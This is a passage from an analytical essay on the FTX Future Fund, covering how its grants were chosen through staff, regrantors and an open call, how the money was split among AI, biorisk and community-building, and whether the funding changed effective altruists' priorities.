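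The Fund backed only one side of this division. Commenting on Beckstead and colleagues' announcement, a reader called JackM pointed out that the Fund overlapped with Open Philanthropy mainly on AI and biosecurity, because Open Philanthropy was not solely longtermist. The Fund was therefore continuous with only part of Open Philanthropy's giving. Global health and farm animals received about 57% of the movement's giving in 2021, or roughly $239 million based on Benjamin Todd's estimate of the total. Adding the $132 million that the Fund had committed by June 2022, and leaving everything else the same, would cut their share to 43% without anyone changing their mind or losing a grant.

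In politics and policy, at least, Bankman-Fried wanted to get ahead of the community. He told 80,000 Hours that too few effective altruists were going into the field, and he compared it to AI in its early days. He expected people to distrust the rough calculations in its favor at first, and everyone to accept them a few years later. He thought a funder could sometimes act before that happened. If he had succeeded, his grants would have come before the agreement and might have helped to produce it.

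Donors can also entrench the views of the people who persuaded them. Once Karnofsky had decided that effective altruists were often right, he wanted more of them. He wrote in 2016 that one of the best things philanthropists can do is help communities that deeply share their values to grow, and Open Philanthropy became interested in grants for that purpose, with Beckstead in charge. Bankman-Fried did something similar on a smaller scale. *Sam Bankman-Fried*, by 80,000 Hours, says he gave money to 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had been promoting when the two first met. A community that grows this way may see its size as a sign that its arguments are good, even though part of the growth came from a donor who already agreed.

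The 2019 survey is better evidence about FTX than about donors in general. It rules out FTX's money as the source of the shift toward longtermism up to that point, because FTX had barely started, but it doesn't rule out Open Philanthropy's, which had been supporting AI safety for several years. Rethink Priorities, which analyzes the surveys, found that since 2015 the average rating for global poverty had fallen steadily while the rating for AI risk had risen. But its researchers warned that people who prioritized global poverty might have dropped out while longtermists joined, which would change the averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

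### The common-cause problem

When funding and attention rise together, one may be causing the other, or a shared belief may be causing both. It is hard to tell which. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, and 200 of them think AI is the most important cause. Somebody publishes a persuasive book about AI. A few years later 500 members hold that view, and one of them, who has become rich, is giving $50 million a year to the cause.

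In one version of the story, the book persuades 300 people, including the donor. The grants let people do work they already wanted to do, but don't change anyone's mind. Without the donor, 500 members would still put AI first.

In another version, the book persuades only 100 people, again including the donor. The grants then pay for fellowships, retreats and jobs, which persuade another 200. Without the donor, only 300 members would put AI first.

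In both versions, support rises from 20% to 50% while funding rises from nothing to $50 million. No one could tell from these figures alone whether the money changed 200 people's minds or none.

Dates can help distinguish the two versions. Just before the first grant, AI has 500 supporters in the first version and 300 in the second, so it matters that much of the case for longtermism came before FTX. But people can also respond to money they expect to arrive, and Todd was publicly counting the FTX founders' billions in July 2021, seven months before the Fund opened.

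A better test would be whether support lasts after the money is gone. If the donor goes bankrupt, the first community should still have about 500 supporters of AI as a priority. The second might fall back toward 300, or it might stay at 500 if the fellowships and retreats convinced people. So continued support after November 2022 would not prove that money had never mattered.

A fall would be ambiguous too. Bankman-Fried was the most famous person acting on effective altruism's ideas, so his fraud might have driven people away from those ideas even if they had never wanted a grant.

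### What this view predicts

If shared beliefs came first, the Fund's grants should resemble what a longtermist would have recommended in 2019. AI, biosecurity and building the movement should have received most of the money, and economic growth and space governance much less. Large grants to causes that few longtermists had cared about would count against the view. Grants to familiar causes would be weaker evidence for it, because a donor who only amplified one side of the community would have made the same grants.

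If this view is right, the Fund would also have converted few outsiders. Most people who applied to work on its causes would already have favored them, and outside academics would have treated a grant like any other research funding, without changing how they ranked causes. Support for AI safety among existing members was rising well before 2022, so a further rise that year would be little evidence that the Fund changed their views unless it was faster than before.

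If shared beliefs came first, people should have kept their priorities after FTX collapsed. Some would have looked for other funders, taken lower pay or carried on in their spare time. If the scandal put people off, it should have hurt effective altruism and longtermism in general, and causes that had relied on the Fund should not have lost more support than causes that Open Philanthropy funded.

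Kaplan also guessed that other donors in the community would keep funding many of the projects that FTX had started. But if Open Philanthropy provided most of the money, this continued funding would be weak evidence about what everyone else believed.

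## Who decided which grants were made

Staff at the Future Fund approved every grant, but they did not find all the projects. Some projects came from regrantors, outsiders to whom the team had given budgets. Others came through an open call, which let anyone apply during the Fund's first three weeks. The rest were staff-led, meaning the team found and chose them. If outsiders had directed most of the money, the Fund's spending would have reflected many people's judgment, and it would be harder to argue that a donor and a few staff were setting a whole field's priorities.

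Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, gave figures for each channel about four months after the launch:

| Channel | Grants | Money | Share of money | Average grant | Grants of $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 23% | $185,000 | 11, worth $23 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 20% | $390,000 | 14, worth $15 million |
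| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 55% | $2.9 million | 16, worth $71 million |

(The rows add up to slightly less than the $132 million total because of rounding.)

Regrantors made almost two thirds of the grants but gave out less than a quarter of the money. A handful of staff found and chose the projects that received 55% of the total. The same staff decided which open-call applications to fund, so in all they decided where about three quarters of the money went.

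### How the staff chose

In May 2022 Beckstead described the approval process, partly because some people seemed to think it was "YOLO #sendit." A staff member or regrantor recommended a grant. A staff member then screened it for red flags and, if necessary, took it to colleagues who considered legal risks, publicity, harm to the community and interference with other effective altruist funders. Technical experts reviewed it where relevant. Another staff member then endorsed it, and someone Beckstead did not name gave it an independent final review.

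Recipients could refuse grants that the Fund had approved. Max Roser, the founder of the research website Our World in Data, told Fortune that his organization's trustees turned down the Fund's offer of money after doing their own checks.

The team often consulted more than a dozen outside advisers, and Beckstead singled out the help he got from people at Open Philanthropy. Consulting outsiders was sensible for a team of four or five, but some of the advice came from the other big longtermist funder.

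Staff made rough cost-benefit estimates for only a minority of decisions, usually when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all. Otherwise, Beckstead put a lot of weight on how concrete the plans were, how fast the project could reasonably grow and whether it was focused on a key problem. He also kept in mind some standard numbers for the size of each existential risk. He said his views were similar to those of the philosopher Toby Ord, who rated AI as the largest risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

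So cause prioritization was highly centralized, with one person's ranking of risks indirectly influencing many decisions. But the ranking was close to one that Ord had published two years before the Fund opened, which fits the view that the community's beliefs came before the Fund's.

The staff-led grants were large and mostly went to organizations. They included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own longtermist grants, and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team also invested $10 million in HelixNano, a company testing a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19, and gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships to talented high school students.

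Beckstead and colleagues had expected these grants to be pretty good, and thought the best of them would have been funded by someone else anyway. They reported that the results roughly matched, which didn't surprise them because Beckstead had done similar work at Open Philanthropy. If they were right, the Fund's biggest channel changed less than its size suggests. It would still have had some indirect effect, since donors who no longer needed to pay for one project could pay for another.

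The staff's share falls from 55% to 44% if the $15 million grant to Longview is counted as delegated money. The team called the grant another experiment with regranting, this time through an organization, because Longview would choose the final recipients. Delegating this money widened the range of opinion much less than it reduced the staff's share, since the Fund's staff picked Longview and gave it the money for longtermist causes.

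### The open call

The team received more than 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them. Two people reviewed each application, and at least two more experts looked at most of those the team funded. Staff decided on a large majority of applications within about two weeks. About 12% took longer because they were complex, late, expensive or in an unfamiliar field.

Initial reviewers scored the applications out of ten. About a fifth, or 340, scored six or more, and the team funded 18% of these, or about 61. It funded perhaps eight of the other 1,360 or so, which means a low initial score almost always led to rejection.

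The team had hoped to hear from people outside its usual circles, such as technology founders who had read *The Precipice* and wanted to start something, but few applied. Most of the applications it liked came from people who already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism community, though there were exceptions. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, got $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment. In biosecurity, the call produced about as many new projects as the team had expected.

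The call mostly reached people who were already paying attention, so it would be a mistake to conclude that outsiders had little to offer. A reader who posted as Locke_USA pointed out that three weeks was a short time for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in effective altruism to come up with a fundable plan. Another reader, Minh Nguyen, had connections to the movement and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but heard about the Fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed.

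Almost no unsuccessful applicants learned why they were rejected. In the comments on Beckstead's May post, someone named Tee, who had been talking to project leaders, said they were struggling to make sense of the decisions. An established organization might have to explain to its supporters why the movement's most exciting new funder had rejected it, without knowing the reason. Other commenters suggested a few standard replies, such as that a project was out of scope, or that it was in scope but the Future Fund team lacked confidence in its founders. One commenter had worked for TripleByte, a company that screened programmers, and described how its interviewers ticked boxes to send candidates prewritten advice.

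The Fund's team replied that good feedback would take a lot of time, and that with so many applicants, someone was bound to turn a badly worded sentence into a public dispute or a legal threat. These concerns are reasonable, but a one-line reason would have told applicants whether the staff doubted their plan or their cause.

The team judged the open call "fine". It took about twice as long as planned, and staff thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour with their other activities. They had no plans to repeat it in the next few months.

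### Regranting

The FTX Future Fund tried to hand decisions to other people mainly through regranting. It announced the program in February 2022 with 21 regrantors and invited others to apply or recommend someone. By early April there were more than 100. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the bottom of that range. At least 50 more people, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could suggest grants through a streamlined form, and staff gave their suggestions some deference. The team set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial.

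Regrantors had to come up with their own grant ideas and deal with the grantees themselves. Staff then checked each proposal, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach needed to answer an offer from a law firm. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, and he accepted the grant.

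The team wanted regrantors who would find things it was likely to miss. It leaned toward people who did not already have easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. It was also less inclined to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders usually supported. This pushed regrantors toward new and therefore often small projects, and left staff to decide most of the large grants to established organizations.

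By mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more. Eleven grants accounted for about three quarters of the money, so unless several people pooled their budgets, at most 11 regrantors directed most of the program's spending. The largest grant was $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The 110 grants of less than $50,000 totaled $2 million. Many of these paid for people to study or change careers, so the regrantors affected more people than the dollar figures suggest.

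The staff had meant to delegate more than they did. Regrantors would have directed about half of the Fund's money if they had spent the full $100 million and the other channels had made no more grants. In June the regrantors still had more than three months left, and some who had started slowly might have caught up.

Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. It also brought them projects they would not otherwise have heard about, and they liked that it could "cover for our own blind spots".

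### Agreement on 80% of the money

According to the June update, about 80% of the regranted money went to projects that staff would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to anyone. Trusting the regrantors' judgment clearly changed the decision for the remaining $6 million or so, which was 5% of everything the Fund had committed.

Staff might not have made the other grants themselves, because most regrants went to projects that staff would not otherwise have known about. The regrantors greatly widened the search for projects, but it is less clear that their opinions differed from those of the staff.

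The team took the 80% as a good sign. It had worried about wasting money, but the regrantors who did make grants had mostly picked projects that experienced grantmakers also liked, with little supervision. If some projects are better than others, competent judges should agree about many of them.

But people who think alike will also agree, and the team had looked for people like itself. It described regranting as a way to find "people who share our values" and who knew about projects it didn't. It paid regrantors partly according to whether the Fund later supported the projects they had started, and it decided who got a second budget. These rules gave regrantors good reason to think about what Beckstead would like.

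The team selected participants partly at random, which Beckstead said was meant to make the process fairer and to lower the stakes of being left out. A lottery stops staff from choosing only their favorites, but it does little to widen the range of views if everyone in the draw already shares the same outlook. The staff had also promised to be careful about whom they selected.

There is some evidence that regrantors did not serve only to please the donor. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, recalled that former employees, investors or advisers of Bankman-Fried's trading firm who had once had grievances against him went on to advise the Fund, take its grants or work as regrantors. A commenter named huw thought this proved nothing about whether they still distrusted Bankman-Fried, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to the money. That objection is strong, but the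 example still shows that having quarreled with the donor did not disqualify someone from giving away his money. However, these people had mostly come from the same movement as the Fund's staff, so they may well have agreed with him about AI while disagreeing about how to run a company.

Regrantors put about a third of their money into AI, compared with 7% for staff-led grants. They may have had different priorities, or AI may just have had more small new projects to find.

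The 80% is a share of money, not of grants, so a few big decisions dominate it. If staff liked all 11 of the largest regrants, they could have had doubts about most of the money in the smaller ones and still reached 80%. The figure is also the staff's own estimate of what they would have thought of a project if nobody they trusted had recommended it, which is hard for them to know.

Parker Whitfill suggested a better test in a comment on the update. Economists sometimes study judges using randomly assigned cases, since differences in the outcomes must then come from the judges. The Fund had also introduced some randomness, so it could have tested whether grantmakers with different attitudes made better or worse grants. The same method could have shown whether they favored different causes. The team planned to review the program systematically after the trial ended in October, and FTX failed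 in November.

Based on the available evidence, regranting probably widened the choice of people and projects much more than the choice of causes. It gave someone with an unusual plan for preventing pandemics a better chance of getting a grant, but anyone who thought the Fund put too much emphasis on pandemics would have had to persuade a regrantor picked for sharing the Fund's values.

### Keeping the regrantors' names private

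That person would also have had trouble finding a regrantor, because the Fund did not publish their names. When someone asked in February whether it would, the team said it had no plans to do so for now. In July a reader named quinn asked for a list sorted by problem area, so people could write to the regrantors interested in their field.

Several people defended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors on a public list would get far more requests than they could handle. He thought their role was to use what they already knew about the people around them, not to act as a second grants office. Ryan Carey worried that applicants would game the system, and that a single careless regrantor could fund something harmful. Another commenter, Gavin, thought publicity would spoil ordinary friendships in a movement where people often live and work together. Gavin knew a former grantmaker who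 had left the role partly because of the flattery.

Gavin also saw risks in secrecy, including nepotism and too little accountability. The open call had offset these risks by letting strangers apply, but the Fund was not going to run another soon. Gavin suggested that regrantors post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached.

Secrecy also undercut MacAskill's hope that people with unusual ideas could approach several funders, because they had to know a regrantor already or hope that one would notice them. Nor could outsiders check how varied the regrantors' views were, so they had no good way to choose between the two explanations of the 80%.

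### What Bankman-Fried decided

Bankman-Fried chose who would run his foundation, how much it could spend and, at least to some extent, how it presented itself. There is no clear evidence that he picked or blocked particular grants. His trial provides little evidence on this point, since the charges concerned his use of customers' money and not how the Fund's staff compared proposals.

MacAskill gives the fullest account in an interview with Greenberg (2024), *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* By late 2021 Bankman-Fried had put Beckstead in charge. MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser in early 2022 and helped with questions such as how much to spend on different causes, how to think about AI and pandemics, and whom to hire. He met Bankman-Fried alone perhaps half a dozen times, and more often in groups that discussed strategy and cause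 prioritization. It is not clear what Bankman-Fried argued for in those discussions, or whether he changed anyone's mind.

Bankman-Fried did not get his way on everything. According to MacAskill, Bankman-Fried wanted all the giving to go by the name FTX Foundation, but MacAskill thought it was a bad idea to tie a charity to a cryptocurrency company and pushed for a separate brand. The result was the Future Fund, a branch of the foundation that explicitly focused on existential risks. MacAskill, an adviser, therefore had a large part in giving the Fund its identity.

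Bankman-Fried did influence the budget. Around mid-2022, after cryptocurrency prices fell, he told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than he had planned. MacAskill remembered the new figure as still about $100 million over the next year. A smaller budget would have forced the staff to drop or postpone some projects, even if Bankman-Fried never said which.

Michael Lewis saw Bankman-Fried discuss priorities more directly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) uses Lewis's book to describe a meeting in a Bahamas penthouse, where Bankman-Fried and his top lieutenants spent two nights deciding on FTX's philanthropic priorities, concentrating on pandemics and AI. According to the book, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh attended from the business side, along with the Fund's staff and MacAskill. This is the best evidence that FTX insiders other than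 Bankman-Fried had a say in the choice of causes.

The meeting seems to have been in the autumn, because the Chronicle dates it to only weeks before Bankman-Fried's arrest that December. If so, it came after the 262 grants in the June update and can't explain them. The group was planning for $300 million in 2022 and as much as $1 billion in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the cut MacAskill described. Perhaps Bankman-Fried had changed his mind again, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

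He also spoke for the Fund in public at least once. Someone on the FTX side whom others called Sam, evidently Bankman-Fried, joined the argument about feedback under Beckstead's May post. He wrote that the choice was between making no grants and giving most applicants little feedback, and that "We chose the latter." He invited people with complaints about a grant to contact him or Beckstead. He presumably knew something about how the Fund was run, although a donor might say "we" about a decision others had made.

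The account a grant was paid from is weak evidence of who chose it. Beckstead explained that a grant might come from the foundation's nonprofit company or from a board member's donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose owner recommends where the money goes. A board member would have had to agree to a payment from such an account, but may simply have signed whatever the staff sent.

Outside the Fund, Bankman-Fried made very large decisions with little consultation. Lewis reported that he invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, apparently without discussing it with anyone else. That was almost four times what the Fund had committed by June. MacAskill said Bankman-Fried tended to assume he knew better than other people and was not swayed when the consensus was against him. He may not have treated the Fund the same way, however, because he was extremely short of time. MacAskill's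 account may also be affected by the strong reasons he now has to distance himself from Bankman-Fried.

Bankman-Fried probably had little need to interfere. Beckstead's thesis and his record at Open Philanthropy had made his views plain, so anyone who hired him could predict roughly what he would fund. Beckstead would probably have made most of the same grants without further contact with Bankman-Fried, but he could make them only as long as Bankman-Fried kept providing the money.

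## Where the money went

By June 2022 the Future Fund had put almost two thirds of its money into three causes that longtermists already favored: the effective altruism community, protection against biological threats, and AI. The less conventional interests on its list got very little. AI received only 15% of the money, although its share could be well over twice that if grants to the community count as indirect support for AI work.

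### The portfolio in June 2022

Beckstead and colleagues sorted the Fund's first 262 grants and investments by area. The last three columns of the table show how much of each area's money went through regrantors (outsiders with budgets from the Fund), the open call and the Fund's own staff.

| Area | Grants (share) | Money | Share of money | Regranted | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
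| Effective altruism | 61 (23%) | $34M | 26% | $7M | $3M | $24M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 (11%) | $30M | 23% | $1M | $12M | $18M |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 (29%) | $20M | 15% | $11M | $5M | $5M |
| Other | 17 (6%) | $16M | 12% | under $1M | $1M | $15M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 (7%) | $10M | 8% | $3M | $2M | $5M |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 (8%) | $8M | 6% | $4M | $3M | $0 |
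| Economic growth | 9 (3%) | $7M | 5% | $5M | under $1M | $2M |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 (5%) | $3M | 2% | $1M | under $1M | $2M |
| Great power relations | 6 (2%) | $2M | 2% | under $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Research that can help the Fund improve | 4 (2%) | $1M | 1% | under $1M | under $1M | $1M |
| Space governance | 7 (3%) | under $1M | under 1% | under $1M | under $1M | $0 |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 100% | $31M | $27M | $73M |

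(Because of rounding, some rows and columns don't add up exactly.)

If the Fund had been pulling longtermists toward new causes, the effect should have been most visible in economic growth and space governance, but together they got about 6% of the money. The staff made no space governance grants, and regrantors made $5 million of the $7 million in economic growth grants. Outsiders therefore directed more money to the Fund's most noticeable new cause than the people around Bankman-Fried did, though that was only five grants, too few to call a trend.

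The team had put out ideas in space governance to see whether good proposals would come, but it received fewer than it had hoped. This counts against the idea that longtermists would work on whatever a rich donor advertised, although three weeks was little time to take up a new subject. The team also complained that many applicants had shoehorned their projects into its areas of interest, so some people did at least change how they described their work.

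Three deals make up 30% of all the money: $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10 million for the vaccine company HelixNano. HelixNano accounts for a third of the biorisk total. Without it, biorisk and AI would be level at $20 million each, so biorisk's lead over AI is not very meaningful.

### Many AI grants, not much AI money

AI received more grants than any other area, but they averaged about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for all other grants. The Fund gave Thomas Kwa $37,500 for AI safety research, and up to $490,000 to a summer program in which as many as 100 students would spend nine weeks on machine learning and AI safety. AI Impacts, a research group, got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people. Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000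 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

The channels split their money very differently between AI and biorisk. AI got about 35% of the regranted money, 19% of the open-call money and 7% of the staff-led money. Only one of the 25 staff-led grants was for AI. Biorisk got 3% of the regranted money, 44% of the open-call money and 25% of the staff-led money.

The outside regrantors favored AI more than the staff Bankman-Fried had hired. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a donor had pushed AI on a community that would otherwise have cared about something else. One regrant exaggerates the difference, because $5 million of the regrantors' $11 million went to Ought for its research assistant, Elicit. Without Ought, AI's share of the regranted money falls to 23%. But 60 of the 168 regrants were for AI, so the preference did not come from one regrantor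 with a large budget.

The pattern is not conclusive, because the Fund chose the regrantors. Beckstead thought AI was the largest existential risk, and he could have funded AI safety by giving budgets to people who worked on it and letting them find the projects. Regrantors had also used less than a third of their $100 million by June. If they had spent all of it in the same proportions and the other channels had not changed, about $35 million would have gone to AI through regrantors, and AI's share of the whole portfolio would have risen to about 22%.

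The staff may also have made only one AI grant because few AI safety organizations in 2022 could absorb $10 million, which a clinical trial or an international conference program can do fairly easily. Open Philanthropy was also already funding the field. This fits Benjamin Todd's complaint that longtermists were short of people to run large projects. If he was right, AI's low share of the money reflects the supply of projects more than the staff's priorities. Its 29% share of the number of grants is probably a better guide to how many people's work the Fund affected, since a $40,000 grant can pay for a year of someone's work.

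### How much of the community money was for AI

Grants for the effective altruism community complicate the count. A student who joins through a university group may end up working on AI, in which case some of the group's funding was in effect AI funding. Counting all of the community money this way gives an upper bound:

($20 million + $34 million) ÷ $132 million = 41%

If none of the community money counts as AI support, AI's share remains 15%. Each quarter of it that counts adds a little over six percentage points, so AI's share would be 22% if a quarter counted and 28% if half did.

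The largest grants help narrow this down. The $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism supported conferences, student groups and online resources that also served people who cared about malaria or farm animals, so it would be strange to count most of it as AI money. There is a better case for counting the much smaller grant of $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which hosted events, kept an office for effective altruist organizations and ran LessWrong, a center of discussion about AI risk.

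A rough estimate divides the community money between AI and biorisk in the same two-to-three ratio as the Fund's direct grants. AI would then get another $13.6 million, for a total share of 25%. This estimate overstates AI's share by ignoring the other causes that community members worked on, but it may also understate it, because people recruited by these groups may have been more likely to choose AI than biology. A share between 20% and 30% seems most plausible. The share would exceed 30% only if more than half of the community money counted as AI support.

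The AI share could exceed 41%, because the $34 million doesn't include the Longview grant, which appears to be the single $15 million staff-led grant under "Other". Counting all of it as AI money too would raise the share to 52%, but Longview was using the grant for nuclear weapons policy and research on how to compare causes, among other things. The $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship is also hard to classify, since its high school scholars had years to decide what to work on. HelixNano's vaccine had nothing to do with AI safety, and Ought's grant is already in the $20 million.

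The Fund's grants to the movement itself are better evidence of a donor's influence than its work on AI. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by Deccan Herald, that a significant share of the grants went to groups building the movement, and that many of these groups had ties to Bankman-Fried's advisers. Longview listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Both were also trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where MacAskill chaired the British board and Beckstead chaired the American one.

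Longview's position changed especially quickly. It started making nuclear security grants only in December 2021. By July 2022 it had received $15 million from the Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy*. The Fund gave Longview far more power to act on interests it already had.

Funding can also affect a movement's later priorities. If donors pay for conferences and student groups whose organizers are mostly longtermists, more respondents to the next survey may be longtermists, and their views will look independent of the donors. But Open Philanthropy had been paying for the same kind of growth for years, partly under Beckstead, so the Fund was expanding an existing practice.

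### From June to the collapse

*Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. That was $28 million more than in June, when the team said it was likely to make another $25 million of grants soon.

By August, the Fund had made about $32 million in AI safety grants, or 20% of the September total, according to a rough count from its public database. These figures imply that AI got $12 million of the $28 million that the Fund added over the summer, a much larger share than before. Some of the increase could be due to labeling, since the count may have used a different definition of AI safety from the Fund's own staff. An increase would also be expected if regrantors were working through their budgets.

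Gamboa (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million, a total that covers more than the Future Fund. One of those nonprofits, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation Building a Stronger Future, had promised the news organization ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. ProPublica had received a third of it when FTX failed.

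All of these figures mix money that recipients had received with money they were still waiting for. The Fund often promised to pay in installments, especially for multiyear grants. In October the foundation said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Fund, but the Times could not establish how much of this had reached recipients.

After the collapse, a person familiar with the Fund told Bloomberg News that it would never pay about $90 million of the money it had promised. If the Fund had promised $160 million in all, grantees had received about $70 million. The foundation separately said it had given $90 million. If that figure was for money actually paid, the Fund must have promised about $180 million, which is possible because it may have approved more grants after 1 September. Either way, grantees never received about half or more of the promised money.

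The Fund's website listed some grants that the recipients had turned down, including $7.5 million for Our World in Data. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, also declined $485,000 for research on security against biological weapons and asked the Fund to remove the grant from its site. 1Day Sooner, which works on pandemic preparedness and vaccines, did receive its full $350,000 in August but had not spent any of it by November.

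Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by cause of the money the Fund paid out. AI probably made up a larger share of the payments than of the promises, because a small grant to one researcher was more likely to be paid all at once than a multimillion-dollar grant to an institution. The promises are the better measure of what the Fund wanted to support, but they overstate its contribution to what was made possible by about a factor of two.

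### How other funders divided their money

The Fund's 15% share for AI looks slightly higher than that of earlier donors, though the two are hard to compare. By a rough estimate, effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, or about 10% of the $420 million a year that 80,000 Hours estimated the movement was giving. Estimates for 2021 also put the share for AI risk at 10%. A tally of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 onward put its AI safety share at about 12%.

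But those percentages are shares of everything the donors funded, including malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals, while the Fund gave only to longtermist causes. A fair comparison excludes global health and farm animals from the earlier totals. In 2021 those two causes received 57% of the movement's money and AI received 10%, so AI's share of the remaining 43% was 23%. Also excluding near-term US policy, which received 8%, raises AI's share to 29%.

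| | AI | Biorisk | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, 2021 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Without global health and farm animals | 23% | 23% | 53% |
| Without near-term US policy either | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Future Fund, June 2022 | 15% | 23% | 62% |

By this measure, the Fund gave AI a smaller share than the movement's donors had the year before. Even the August figure of 20% is below the range estimated for 2021. The 2021 estimates are rough, and a difference of a few points could easily be an error, but they don't support the claim that the Fund raised AI's standing relative to other longtermist causes. The growth was in "everything else", mainly the community and programs for talented people.

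The Fund mattered much more in dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, gave at most about $23 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which takes donations from the public and from Open Philanthropy, gave less than $6 million between 2017 and 2022. The Future Fund promised $32 million for AI safety in about six months, which was more than the other two funds combined and close to what the whole movement had spent on AI safety in 2019.

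AI safety had received cryptocurrency money before the Future Fund. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $4 million. Together, the two gifts were about as much as the Future Fund had promised for AI by June 2022.

Open Philanthropy, the movement's main donor, had also been turning toward longtermism before Bankman-Fried's money added to the shift. In his 2021 post for 80,000 Hours, Todd noted that it had reduced its giving to GiveWell's recommended charities since 2017 because it had decided to set aside more for longtermist causes, where it was spending more slowly.

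### The investment in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried made his biggest AI investment outside the Fund. In late 2021 he paid $500 million for a 13.5% stake in Anthropic, then a little-known AI company, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The price implies that the whole company was worth about $3.7 billion. Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models, had started earlier that year under Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive.

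When Anthropic announced the $580 million funding round, it named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who were on the FTX Foundation's board, also invested, as did Tallinn. The Future Fund did not, though it could in principle have bought shares in an AI company, since it made other investments, including the one in HelixNano.

Adding the $500 million that went to Anthropic to both the Fund's AI safety grants and its September total would raise AI's share from 20% to 81%. There is some case for counting it, since Anthropic called itself a safety and research company and said the money would help it study how to make large models safer. Grigera Naón also reports that Bankman-Fried's interest came partly from a worry about powerful AI that he shared with Amodei.

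The case against is stronger. A donor who buys shares expects to own something valuable, and Anthropic was building the kind of system safety researchers worry about, so people who agreed about the risk could disagree about whether the investment reduced it. Bankman-Fried made the investment before the Fund opened, and the Fund's staff did not choose it over grants for pandemics or nuclear policy. The investment is good evidence that he took AI seriously, and that his enthusiasm did not lead to a large AI share in the staff-led grants. It is much weaker evidence about how the community ranked its causes, although with another half a billion dollars Anthropic could hire people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

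The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the company's Anthropic stake in 2024 to help repay customers. They first sold about two thirds of it for $884 million. The largest buyer, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, bought nearly $500 million worth, and Bankman-Fried's old employer Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The rest sold for more than $450 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion and the profit to about $800 million, according to The Block's *FTX offloads remaining Anthropic shares as bankruptcy cost surpasses $700 million*.

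The managers sold FTX's Anthropic shares early. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its first public share offering, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Days before, Grigera Naón had put the value of FTX's former shares at about $35 billion, more than 200 times what the Fund had promised by September 2022. Bankman-Fried has criticized the managers for selling. But when he bought the shares, he was illegally using customers' money to make other investments, and those customers had a claim on FTX's assets before any charity did.

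## Whether the money changed what people believed and worked on

There is good evidence that the Future Fund's money changed what some people worked on, but much weaker evidence that it changed which causes they thought most important. People can take a grant for work they already believed in, and people who never apply for one can start to take a cause seriously because a rich donor is funding it, so the Fund's spending is a poor guide to what the community thought. Better evidence comes from how applicants behaved, what students did with small grants, what happened when the Fund paid people to disagree with it, and how effective altruists answered surveys before and after 2022.

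### How people used the Fund's lists

The Fund published its areas of interest along with a longer list of projects it hoped somebody would start. Applicants who forced their projects to fit these areas were adapting to the donor, but they may have changed only how they described their work, as academics often do when they apply for government grants.

Beckstead and colleagues thought their list had played a major role in shaping about four of the 69 projects they funded through the open call. One was Apollo Academic Surveys, which got $250,000 to collect the views of experts in many academic fields. Another planned to forecast trends from Our World in Data.

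Luke Freeman, who then ran Giving What We Can, commented in July 2022 that he had shared the Fund's lists several times with "very promising people" who had no fixed cause and wanted to do as much good as they could. I expect this kind of influence to matter more than shoehorning, because these people had no existing project to disguise and the lists could influence them even if they didn't want a grant.

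A career list based on the Fund's interests also left out malaria and farmed animals. Freeman did not say what any of these people went on to do, and he presumably pointed them to other resources too.

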